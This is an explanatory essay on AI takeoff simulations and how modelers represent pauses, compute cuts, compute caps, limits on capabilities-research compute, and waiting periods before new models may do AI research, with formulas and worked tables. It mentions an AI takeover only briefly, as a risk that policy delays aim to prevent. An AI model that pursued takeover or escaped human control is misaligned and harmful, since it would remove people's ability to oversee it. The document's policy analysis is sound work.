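# Regulation, pauses and public backlash as outside shocks in AI takeoff simulations

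## What takeoff simulations contain, and why politics enters from outside

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human experts. Several research groups have built computer simulations of it. They start from current figures for computing power and algorithms, apply a set of equations step by step, and produce dates for milestones, such as when AI could take over all the coding at an AI company or do every cognitive task in the economy.

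The equations in takeoff simulations cover computation, software, automation and, in some models, money, but not elections, courts or parliaments. To estimate how a licensing law or a wave of public anger would change the projected dates, a researcher has to edit the simulation by hand, and the result depends a good deal on which quantity they edit.

### The loop

Takeoff models usually measure AI progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic operations, used to train AI models. Software efficiency is the capability that one FLOP yields with current algorithms, relative to a base year. For example, if one FLOP with 2025 algorithms achieves as much as ten did with 2020 algorithms, the effective compute of a 2025 training run is ten times its FLOP count, with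 2020 as the base year.

More effective compute makes AI more capable, which speeds up AI research. That research makes software more efficient, which increases effective compute again. Some models add a second feedback loop through the economy, in which AI raises output and part of the extra output pays for more chips.

For the step from research to better software, modelers borrow an equation from the economics of growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has a bare version of it:

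$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the level of the algorithms, $E$ is the compute used to research them, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are positive numbers. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that, because $\beta$ is positive, the percentage growth of $A$ falls as $A$ rises unless $E$ keeps growing, which reflects ideas getting harder to find. The equation has no term for labor, human or artificial, so an AI that writes excellent code does not speed up progress, and software alone cannot produce runaway growth on a fixed stock of chips. In such a model, a cut in research compute slows algorithmic progress as well as training runs, but the same cut may have less effect in a model where AI does much of the research.

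### Three ways round it

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, set the pattern for later work. Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. He guessed that training AI to perform all the tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to perform 20% of them, though he found anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

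At each step, Davidson's model multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the share of tasks that AI can do. In a simplified version of how automation raises output, AI takes over half of all tasks and people move to the other half, which doubles output. With unlimited AI workers on the automated half, output could rise about eightfold before the tasks left to people prevented any further increase. The model applies this logic to software research, chip research and GDP, so the next step begins with better software, cheaper computation and a larger economy to pay for training. In his best-guess runs, takeoff lasted about twelve years without the effects of automation and about five with them. Across 10,000 runs with varied parameters, the median was 2.9 years.

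Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the work of a research institute that studies trends in AI, treats the circuit through the economy in much more detail. Output that goes into AI can buy chips, fund research on better chips or fund research on better algorithms. Effective compute $C$ then changes as follows:

$$\dot{C} = C\,\frac{\dot{S}}{S} - \delta_Q C + I_q H S$$

The first term is the gain from better software $S$, which upgrades every installed chip. The second is the loss from wear and obsolescence, around 30% of the stock a year. The third is new purchases, where $I_q$ is the rate of investment and $H$ is the efficiency of the hardware bought. Faster expansion costs extra because chip factories take roughly two years to build, and the cost rises more than quadratically with the pace of expansion.

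Some of the compute goes into training, which widens the range of tasks AI can do. The rest runs "digital workers" on tasks AI can already do. Both raise output, which funds more compute. In GATE, AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, not by doing research itself, because software efficiency in the equations depends on spending.

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025 and has revised it since. The group points out that compute and algorithms both advanced faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, his model puts the arrival of AI that can do nearly everything in the late 2020s or early 2030s, compared with 2040 under his own settings.

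Their own model leaves out the wider economy and follows one leading AI company. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace the company's whole coding staff. The forecasters estimate when AC will arrive by extending a trend from METR, an organization that measures the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, in human working time. They then correct for slower growth in inputs and for the help AI gives to research. After AC, the main driver is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding gets experiments running sooner and better taste extracts more from each, so both raise software efficiency. Software efficiency and training compute together determine the AI's next level of coding skill and taste.

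The last milestone is superintelligence (ASI), AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasters define "much better" as a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional. More coding ability helps less and less once experiments are waiting for chips, so whether the company reaches ASI within months or stalls depends largely on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Using the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 26% chance of less than a year between AC and ASI. He raised that to 30% based on his own judgment.

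AI Futures Project does not model the automation of chip design, chip production or the general economy. The simulated company's chip supply follows a curve that the forecasters set beforehand, however capable its AI becomes.

| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Partly an output: the model computes chip quality and GDP, while the modeler sets how fast spending shares grow | Output | Input series |
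| Investment | Growth rates from the modeler, plus an effect of computed GDP | Output | No separate variable; implicit in the compute series |
| Software efficiency | Output | Output | Output |
| Other inputs | Compute needed for full automation; background growth in labor and productivity | Compute needed for full automation; population growth; constant productivity outside AI | Size of the human workforce; the METR trend |
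| Who decides | Nobody | One planner | Nobody |
| Progress measure | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Share of tasks automated | AC to ASI |

Economists call a quantity endogenous when the model computes it and exogenous when the modeler supplies it. Compute is endogenous in GATE and exogenous in the AI Futures Model, so the two handle a chip restriction differently. In the AI Futures Model, the modeler enters a lower compute curve and reruns the equations, but the model doesn't redirect the money that the company no longer spends on chips. In GATE, the modeler adds a constraint and the model reallocates resources across the whole economy. If the constraint limits training, the freed compute can run more digital workers on tasks AI can already do, or the economy can buy fewer chips and more of everything else.

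GATE's baseline version also assumes perfect foresight, so a limit that takes effect in 2030 shapes investment from the start of the simulation. Real investors may learn of a law only when a legislature passes it. An optional part of GATE allows for uncertainty, but only about how much compute automation requires, so a sudden political change is hard to model in GATE.

### Who decides

All the decisions in GATE belong to one benevolent planner. The planner divides output between consumption and the various kinds of investment, splits compute between training and use, and assigns workers to tasks, with the aim of making this quantity as large as possible:

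$$\int_0^\infty u\big(c(t)\big)\,e^{-(\beta-g_L)t}\,dt, \qquad \text{where } u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}$$

In words, it is the satisfaction $u$ that a representative household gets from consumption $c$, added up over all future time. The parameter $\beta$ sets how heavily the planner discounts the future, $g_L$ is population growth, and $\eta$ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Because one household stands for everybody, a worker whose job goes to AI consumes the same average as the owner of the data center, even in the setting where displaced workers leave the labor force for good. The model therefore has no one who loses relative to anyone else, and it does not include objections, voting or regulation.

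*GATE* explains that Epoch AI used a planner to avoid arbitrary choices about how AI markets work. The paper lists the absence of competing firms among the model's limitations and describes rules that keep AI out of occupations such as law as a possible addition to later versions. It still presents the model as a way to explore policy, since users can cap large training runs, tax hardware, or subsidize or tax AI research.

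In the baseline version, a cap on training cannot make the household better off, whatever numbers the user enters. The planner maximizes only consumption, and adding a constraint to a maximization problem can never raise the maximum. A run can show how long a cap postpones automation, but not whether the cap is worth having, because the objective leaves out the harms that might justify it.

Nobody in Davidson's model optimizes anything. Investment follows growth rates that he assumed, including a surge once the world notices what AI is worth. He called these "hacky assumptions" and said he had not modeled the incentives behind them. He also knowingly left out politics. His final probabilities account for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution, such as delaying deployment by more than six months.

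Davidson considered regulation and backlash as sources of lag, but expected them to have little effect on the activities that matter for takeoff. He reasoned that AI research and chip production are not customer-facing, so they meet fewer rules and less hostility from people who distrust AI. That argument is persuasive about a consumer boycott, but much less so about a law aimed at AI laboratories or their data centers, which would apply directly to the activities he thought were sheltered.

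### A shock as five choices

An exogenous shock is a change that the modeler imposes on a simulation, unlike an endogenous response, which the simulation itself generates. In GATE, for example, investment rises in response to output. None of the three models has a variable for public opinion or law, so policy can enter them only as an exogenous shock.

To specify an outside shock, the modeler has to decide which variable changes, by how much, from when, for how long, and what happens afterward. Political proposals rarely settle all five. For example, the United States and China might agree to stop training larger AI models once AI can replace a company's programmers, until safety research has caught up. To simulate that agreement in something like the AI Futures Model, the modeler would first have to translate it into a list of these five choices.

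- The variable is the leading company's training compute. Experiments and automated researchers, which also use research compute, carry on as before.
- The size is a freeze: training compute stays at its level on the first day of the pause.
- The start is the arrival of AC in that run, whatever the date.
- The duration is two years.
- At the end, training compute grows again at its old rate from the frozen level.

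Several items on the list involve a decision that the original sentence left open. The model has no variable for safety, so it can't represent "until safety research has caught up", and two years is the modeler's guess. The freeze applies only to physical computation. Software efficiency keeps rising, which raises effective compute, so AI keeps improving even during a pause that a newspaper would describe as total. To prevent that, a modeler would have to freeze experiments as well.

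The modeler can start the pause at a calendar date or at a capability level. With a fixed date, such as January 2029, some runs will have already passed AC when the pause begins, while others will be years short of it. Using a capability level avoids this and makes the date of the pause depend on the simulated AI. The pause is still an outside shock, though it may look like an endogenous response, because the modeler has decided in advance that it will come and how strict it will be.

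The last item is the easiest to overlook. The company might instead have stockpiled chips during the pause and started using them all on the day it ended. Modelers call such a stockpile a compute overhang, and using it can make up part of the lost time.

### Delay and slowdown factor

Modelers run the simulation with and without the shock and report the difference as either a delay or a slowdown factor. A delay is how much later, in calendar time, a stated milestone arrives with the shock. A slowdown factor is how many times longer it takes to get from one capability level to another.

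Suppose a run without any policy reaches AC in January 2030 and ASI in January 2032. A pause that starts at AC and moves ASI to January 2035 delays ASI by three years. It also lengthens takeoff, the time from AC to ASI, from two years to five, a slowdown factor of 2.5. If a chip shortage in the late 2020s instead moves AC to January 2033 and ASI to January 2035, ASI is also delayed by three years, but takeoff still lasts two years, so the slowdown factor is 1.

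For two milestones A and B that lie $T$ years apart without the policy, the two measures are related by

$$\text{slowdown factor} = 1 + \frac{\text{delay to B} - \text{delay to A}}{T}$$

Because $T$ is in the denominator, a modest policy can look dramatic when takeoff would have been short. Three extra years between AC and ASI give a factor of 2.5 if takeoff would have lasted two years, and a factor of 7 if it would have lasted six months. Someone who wants time for legislation or safety work during takeoff cares about the years added between A and B, and calculating those from the factor requires knowing $T$. A delay to ASI on its own does not show whether the extra time comes before takeoff or during it.

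When a modeler varies the parameters over thousands of runs, they should estimate the policy's delay by comparing each run with one that differs only in the policy. Subtracting the median date without the policy from the median date with it can give a different figure, because the two median runs may have quite different parameters. Runs in which the policy prevents the milestone entirely need separate treatment, because their delay has no finite value.

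Comparing twin runs removes some of the forecast error, such as part of the error from a mistaken estimate of today's compute that both runs share. It does not remove an error in the strength of the feedback loop, because the loop determines how far a shock to one variable spreads to the others. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about GATE's public version. The outputs depend on the assumptions entered, they are not the institute's own forecasts, and the exact numbers deserve considerably less trust than the general pattern. The same caution applies to a precise figure, such as a delay of 3.2 years, from any of these models.

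## Capping or cutting compute

A government can slow AI by capping compute, which stops companies from adding chips, or by cutting it, which takes away chips they already use. In a takeoff simulation, the modeler represents a cap by flattening the compute curve and a cut by dropping the curve to a lower level. A cut is harder to model correctly because the usual formula for effective compute gives wrong results when compute suddenly falls.

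Suppose a treaty permanently removes 90% of a company's research compute on the day the company reaches the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. Research compute covers experiments, automated researchers and training runs, and the company cuts each by 90%. The modeler compares this run with one in which the company keeps its chips but can't add more. The human workforce stays the same size in both runs. The slowdown factor therefore measures the effect of a cut relative to a freeze, and the slowdown relative to business as usual would be larger.

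### Old training and new algorithms

The AI Futures Model multiplies a company's training compute by its current software efficiency. Training compute here is a stock, the total the company has used for training so far. Losing chips reduces a flow, the amount of training the company can do per year. The formula doesn't include that flow, so the modeler has to work out how the cut affects the stock.

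Modelers could simulate a cut by dividing the compute stock by ten. Effective compute then drops tenfold immediately, as if the company had to delete its best model and retrain on the smaller budget. A real company would keep the model, go on improving it and use it for research, so this method overstates the slowdown.

Alternatively, they could keep the stock and let it grow at a tenth of the old rate. The stock then hardly changes, but software efficiency keeps rising and multiplies all of it. Software drives most of the progress in most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, so a cut entered this way slows progress by about half or less. This method understates the slowdown because it lets an algorithm discovered this year improve training runs that ended years ago, without using any more compute. In reality, the company has to use compute to benefit from a new algorithm, and it has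 only a tenth as much.

The repair is to value each FLOP at the software efficiency of the day on which the company spends it:

$$E' = T \cdot S$$

Here $E$ is effective compute, $E'$ is its rate of change, $T$ is training FLOP per year and $S$ is software efficiency. A cut reduces $T$ but not the existing $E$. Better software makes only future training more valuable.

For example, suppose a company has 100 units of accumulated training compute and a software efficiency of 1, so its effective compute is 100. It used to add 100 units a year and can now add only 10, but its software efficiency still doubles over the following year.

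| Method | Effective compute just after the cut | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the stock by ten | 10 | 40 |
| Keep the stock and multiply by current efficiency | 100 | 220 |
| Value each FLOP at the efficiency of its day | 100 | 114 |

The same company either loses 90% of its capability at once, more than doubles it within a year, or gains 14%. But when compute and software both grow at steady rates, multiplying the stock and adding up the flow give the same percentage growth in effective compute. The two results differ only by a constant factor, which drops out when the modeler fits the model to current data. The problem therefore appears only when someone simulates a sharp change in compute.

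The repaired equation still simplifies AI development by treating it as one continuous training run. Companies sometimes train a new model from scratch, for instance to change its architecture, and doing so takes far longer with a tenth of the compute. A real cut would therefore probably slow progress somewhat more than the equation implies.

### The slowdown formula

Let $g$ be the percentage growth rate of effective compute, so $g = E'/E = TS/E$. A tenfold cut in $T$ makes $g$ ten times smaller on the first day. After that,

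$$\frac{g'}{g} = \frac{T'}{T} + \frac{S'}{S} - g$$

$T$ is constant after the cut, so $T'/T$ is zero. Progress therefore speeds up again as long as software efficiency grows faster than effective compute, and its pace becomes steady when the two grow at the same rate. How far it recovers depends on how the cut affects software research.

For that, the model uses the growth equation

$$\frac{S'}{S} = \frac{R}{S^{\,b}}$$

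where $R$ is research effort and $b$ is the difficulty exponent. A larger $b$ means that further improvements get harder to find more quickly. Research effort also depends on compute. If the company's compute falls by a factor $c$, its research effort falls by $c^z$, where $z$ is the elasticity of research effort to compute. With $z = 0.55$, a tenfold cut reduces research effort about 3.5 times.

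A twin of the company that kept its chips would reach the same level of effective compute earlier. When each company reaches that level, their AI systems are equally capable and help research equally, so their research effort differs only by a factor of $c^z$. The company that lost its chips has done less training, so to have reached the same level, its software must be more efficient than the twin's by a factor of $q$.

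Let $N$ be the slowdown factor, the ratio of the twin's rate of progress to the company's. Two equations determine $N$ once growth has settled.

- Software grows more slowly because research effort is lower and because the company is working on harder problems. This gives $N = c^z q^{\,b}$.
- Effective compute grows more slowly because there is less training, although better software makes up part of the loss. This gives $N = c/q$.

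Substituting $q = c/N$ into the first equation gives $N^{1+b} = c^{z+b}$, and so

$$N = c^{\frac{z+b}{1+b}}$$

The result does not depend on capability, so the company is $N$ times slower at every capability level and takes about $N$ times as long to get from one milestone to another.

The formula gives sensible results at both extremes of $b$. As $b$ approaches zero, better software stays easy to find, so the company replaces much of the missing training with better algorithms, and the slowdown shrinks to $c^z$, the loss of research effort. As $b$ becomes very large, the company can't get ahead of its twin in software, so it has to do the same training with a tenth of the compute, and $N$ approaches ten.

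With $c = 10$, $z = 0.55$ and $b = 1$, the exponent is 0.775 and $N$ is about 6. The table shows how progress reaches that point, giving both rates as percentages of the twin's rate at the same capability.

| Software efficiency relative to twin | Growth of software | Growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 28% | 10% |
| 1.3 | 22% | 13% |
| 1.7 | 17% | 17% |

With these values, the adjustment is nearly complete by the time effective compute has tripled. Until then, the company is slower than the formula implies, which matters most when the milestones are close together.

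The same values give a factor of 1.7 for halving compute and about 35 for cutting it a hundredfold. The second figure is not very reliable, because $z$ probably doesn't stay constant over such a large change.

### How much the estimate varies

Simulations from 2026 tested this reasoning in a version of the AI Futures Model that uses $E' = T \cdot S$. Across runs with varied parameters, a tenfold compute cut during takeoff gave a median slowdown factor of about 6, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. At the median parameters, the factor stayed between 5.2 and about 6 regardless of the capability level when the cut began.

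A cut two years before AC gave a median of about 5, probably because compute constrains research less at that stage. The AI Futures Model estimates that, under present conditions, ten times as much compute for experiments raises research effort about 2.5 times ($z = 0.4$). Once AI makes coding labor abundant, chips for experiments become the main constraint and $z$ rises.

The formula shows how far such differences matter for a tenfold cut:

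| | $b = 0.3$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z = 0.4$ | 3.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| $z = 0.55$ | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| $z = 0.7$ | 5.9 | 7.1 | 8.4 |

Most of the spread in the simulations comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving today, because modelers use that rate to infer $b$. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, $b$ equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of software efficiency. Suppose research effort doubles every year and $z = 0.55$. If software efficiency triples every year, $b$ is about 0.63 and the slowdown is 5.3. If software efficiency grows tenfold every year, $b$ is 0.3 and the slowdown is 4.5. Faster software progress today implies that good ideas are easier to find, so a company can do more to work around a shortage of chips.

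The elasticity $z$ is the other important source of uncertainty, and there is little evidence for its value. The forecasters estimated it by asking AI researchers how much a change in compute would affect their work, but those researchers have little experience of reorganizing their work after losing nine-tenths of their chips. The assumption that the company cuts compute equally for training, experiments and automated research tends to exaggerate the slowdown, since a company could protect the most valuable use.

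### Stopping growth without taking chips away

Under a cap on compute growth, the company loses only the chips it would have bought later, so the effect builds up over time and depends heavily on when the cap starts. Runs of the AI Futures Model show the size of this dependence. They use the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's forecasters, and stop the growth of compute for both training and experiments.

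| Compute growth stops | AC arrives | Time from AC to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

A cap in 2027 makes the remaining time to AC about four times as long, which a rough calculation can explain. Compute for experiments is growing about threefold a year and the human workforce about twofold, and the forecasters expect both to slow by 2030. Given the estimated effect of each on research, compute accounts for around 70% of the growth in research effort. Without compute growth, the growth rate of software efficiency gradually falls toward 30% of what it would have been, averaging perhaps half over the first dozen years. The cap also stops growth in training compute, which had provided about half of all progress. The other half, from software, continues at roughly half speed, so overall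 progress runs at about a quarter of its original pace.

By 2029, the simulated company already has most of the chips it needs for AC, so the cap delays AC by only about a year. However, the cap triples the length of takeoff.

In the opposite case, compute is cut but then continues to grow. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a much simpler takeoff model, in which the pace of progress depends on the AI's current capability and the square root of research compute. The model does not include a stock of past training. Installed compute doubles every six months, and takeoff, defined as the time from AC to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, lasts 18 months at full speed. Halving the share of compute that goes to research extends takeoff to only 22.1 months.

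Gan's equation also gives results for a tenfold cut and for a freeze at the start of takeoff:

| Length of takeoff | Compute doubles every six months | Compute stays at its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Full research compute | 18 months | 32 months |
| A tenth of research compute | 33 months | 100 months |

With frozen compute, the tenfold cut makes takeoff 3.2 times as long, which matches the slowdown formula for $z = 0.5$ and $b = 0$. With growing compute, the same cut makes it only 1.8 times as long, because the company regains its original research compute after 20 months. The 18 months and the growth rate are illustrative inputs, so the absolute dates are not very informative. But the comparison shows that a treaty that removes chips and lets companies replace them would slow takeoff far less than the factor of 6 suggests.

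### A forecast in which compute sets the pace

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* considers a milder change, in which compute keeps growing but more slowly. The forecast derives the slowdown from a company's spending plans, but a modeler could enter a legal limit on growth in the same way.

The forecast concerns METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with a given reliability, such as 50%. The derivation starts from the assumption that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the level of the algorithms. When compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, the study's growth equation makes the growth rate of the algorithms settle at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate, where $\lambda$ measures the returns to experiments and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

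$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\left(g_{\text{training}} + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_{\text{experiments}}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, both growth rates equal the growth rate of the total. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

That conclusion requires $\gamma$ to be constant. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, as a constant $\gamma$ would produce. The researchers also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each group of results, and 95% after a correction for inefficient training. The researchers did not consider the test decisive,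 because the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models and two families are a small sample.

They projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information, and assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue afterward. They also assumed that FLOP per dollar would improve at its past rate. On this path, compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028, then more slowly. AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

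A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them would come after it begins. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone expected at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one expected at the start of 2032 would arrive four years late. If larger models also bring diminishing gains, as the leveling off suggests, the delays would be longer. A version of the forecast that allows for this raises the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

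For the same reason, the delays depend heavily on the trend before the slowdown. The forecast extends a doubling time of seven months, but AI Futures Project noted in December 2025 that the recent doubling time was closer to four months. At that pace, AI would be able to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability around the end of 2027, before OpenAI's projected compute growth slows, so most of the four-year delay would disappear.

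The equation is also unsuitable for modeling an outright cut. With the estimated $\gamma$ of 0.45, a tenfold drop in training compute would immediately reduce the time horizon almost threefold, which repeats the mistake of erasing capability that a company already has.

### Why the compute-only assumption matters

The researchers acknowledge that their forecast rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, because its growth equation has no term for labor. Their results apply only if compute is the constraint, or until such a takeoff begins.

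If the equation includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small even though the estimate used here gives labor about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research. This is partly because the human workforce grows much more slowly than compute, but AI workers could multiply much faster than human ones.

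Suppose AI did all the research labor, and the number of AI workers that a fixed supply of chips could run rose in proportion to the level of the algorithms, $A$. The growth equation would become

$$\frac{A'}{A} \propto A^{\alpha\lambda-\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of labor. Growth accelerates without any new chips if $\alpha\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. The study's figures are 0.67 for $\alpha$ and 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, which gives 0.64, so progress would still slow down. It would take almost three times as long to lose half its speed as in the compute-only version, however, and this calculation counts only the number of AI workers. Any improvement in their judgment would push the total higher. In AI Futures Project's simulations, improvements in research taste alone are enough to make successive doublings of research speed come faster in 38% of runs. In the median run,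 each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

The disagreement is largely about how well thinking can replace experiments. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), calculated how much faster than today software could improve with unlimited cognitive labor and no additional compute. The answer depends on a substitution parameter $\rho$, which is negative when labor and compute complement each other. If the two start with equal weight, the maximum speedup is $2^{-1/\rho}$. Epoch AI's value of −0.4 gives a maximum of about 6, while economic estimates from −1.2 to −0.15 give maximums from about 2 to 100. The compute-only equation is more restrictive than even the low end of that range, since unlimited labor brings no speedup in it.

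If software drives the takeoff, a cap on compute growth loses much more of its effect than a cut does. If AI could go from AC to ASI in six months on the chips a company already had, a ban on new chips would not delay it. A tenfold cut in compute would still reduce both training and experiments, and if it slowed progress by a factor of 6, the six months would become three years.

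## Restricting the use of compute and AI models inside AI companies

A government can also slow AI research without changing how many chips a company has. It can limit the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, which covers the experiments, data generation and training runs that make AI more capable. Or it can bar the company from using its newest models for that research.

To simulate a limit on the share of compute that a company can use for research, the modeler multiplies research compute by a fraction. To simulate a limit on the company's use of its AI models, the modeler makes research speed depend on the AI that the company had some weeks or months earlier. The compute limit causes most of its delay early in takeoff, while the limit on models matters more once progress is fast.

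### A limit on the share of compute

The AI Futures Model's forecasters simulated a share limit on AI companies' compute in August 2026 for *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project's proposals for American regulation. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve external customers and at least 25% for safety research with published code and results, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research.

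In the simulation, the limit starts when the company reaches AC. Safety research can also make AI more capable, so the forecasters assumed that it contributes as much to capabilities as another 5% of compute would. The company therefore advances as if it devoted 10% of its compute to capabilities.

The size of this cut depends on how much of its compute the company previously used for capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example compute budget in which capabilities research takes about 66%, counting customer traffic that the company reuses as training data. Going from 66% to 10% is a 6.6-fold cut. With $z = 0.55$ and $b = 1$, the slowdown formula for compute cuts gives a factor of about 4.3 if total compute stays constant. This is a rough calculation, not a result of the August simulation.

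Larsen and Dean, who also work on the AI Futures Project's proposals, suggested a simpler rule in November 2026 that would cap capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027. In principle, the cap covers all compute that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. They roughly estimate that it would delay the intelligence explosion (the very fast progress they expect once AI automates AI research) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to put a more durable policy in place.

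Cutting the share from 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold reduction, which gives a slowdown factor of about 3 under the formula. But the formula assumes a fixed stock of chips, and a company under a share limit keeps buying more, so the delay might not be more than a year.

### How growing compute limits the delay

Suppose that total compute triples every year, about as fast as compute for experiments is growing now. On the first day of the 15% cap, the company has 4.4 times less capabilities compute than an otherwise identical company without the cap. The unrestricted company had that amount 16 months earlier. Since total compute keeps tripling every year for both, the restricted company stays 16 months behind in capabilities compute.

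The restricted company also enters the cap with better AI and better software than the twin had 16 months before. It should therefore reach every milestone at most 16 months after the twin, however distant the milestone is. In general,

$$\text{maximum delay in years} = \frac{\ln c}{\ln G}$$

where $c$ is the factor by which the cap cuts capabilities compute and $G$ is the factor by which total compute grows each year. This ceiling applies to any simulation in which total compute follows the same path with and without the cap, and in which more compute or better AI never slows research. In Gan's takeoff model, which meets both conditions, the tenfold cut with growing compute added 15 months, and the ceiling is 20.

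The table gives the ceiling for a company that used to spend 66% of its compute on capabilities.

| Share left for capabilities | Compute triples every year | Compute doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 months | 14 months |
| 15% | 16 months | 26 months |
| 10% | 21 months | 33 months |
| 5% | 28 months | 45 months |

Larsen and Dean's estimate of one year is within the 16-month ceiling. Tightening the cap from 15% to 5% adds only a year to the ceiling if compute triples annually. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a similar point about the American lead. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind by less than the share suggests.

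To keep capabilities compute at its first-day level, a government would have to divide the share by three every year, from 15% to 5% and then to 1.7%. The AI Futures Project recommends measuring the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjusting the floors to match. A modeler who enters one fixed percentage leaves out this adjustment and may understate the delay.

The ceiling also helps explain why the starting date matters. When the forecasters tried different dates, an earlier start lengthened the time to AC but lengthened takeoff by less. A cap that begins years before AC may have caused most of the delay it can by the time takeoff begins.

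Revenue could speed up the erosion. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that cuts capabilities research to about 20% of its compute raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The extra sales could pay for more chips, although prices would probably fall if every company sold more. The AI Futures Model cannot show either effect because its chip supply is preset.

### A limit on which models may do research

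Under another rule in the August proposals, companies could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still sell access to newer models and continue training their successors.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a shorter wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). One of the essay's five proposed principles for American legislation is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially.

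Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as a trial and may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Separately, the company postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks.

In simulations with the latest version of the AI Futures Model, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The effect is modest because the company continues its research with the best model that has completed the wait, and that model is only slightly behind the newest one.

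Lifland (2026) reports the delays to two earlier milestones in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The first is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which performs at the level of the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. The second is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to ASI |
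|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The estimates are consistent with each other, but they all come from the AI Futures Project's modeling, so they are not independent evidence. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities.

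Amodei argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that the wait he proposes would provide only a fraction of that time. Their result does not establish how long a wait should be. Lifland supports the proposal but asks for a longer wait.

### Why the delay is longer than the wait

Each improved model has to wait before it can help to build the next one, so the delays accumulate. A toy equation illustrates this. It is much simpler than the AI Futures Model and is not part of it:

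$$A'(t) = k\,A(t-w)$$

Here $A$ is the AI's capability as a researcher, $w$ is the waiting period in years and $k$ is the yearly growth rate of capability without a wait. The speed of research at time $t$ depends on the AI that existed at time $t-w$. If capability grows at a steady rate $g$, then $A$ is proportional to $e^{gt}$, and substituting this into the equation gives

$$g = k\,e^{-gw}$$

The unknown $g$ appears on both sides because slower growth makes an old model less outdated. A 60-day-old model is far behind when capability doubles every month, but only a little behind when it doubles every year.

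With $k = 3$ per year, capability doubles every 84 days without a wait. The equation then gives these results:

| Waiting period | Growth rate $g$ per year | How many times slower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 days | 2.70 | 1.11 |
| 60 days | 2.12 | 1.42 |
| Nine months | 1.21 | 2.48 |

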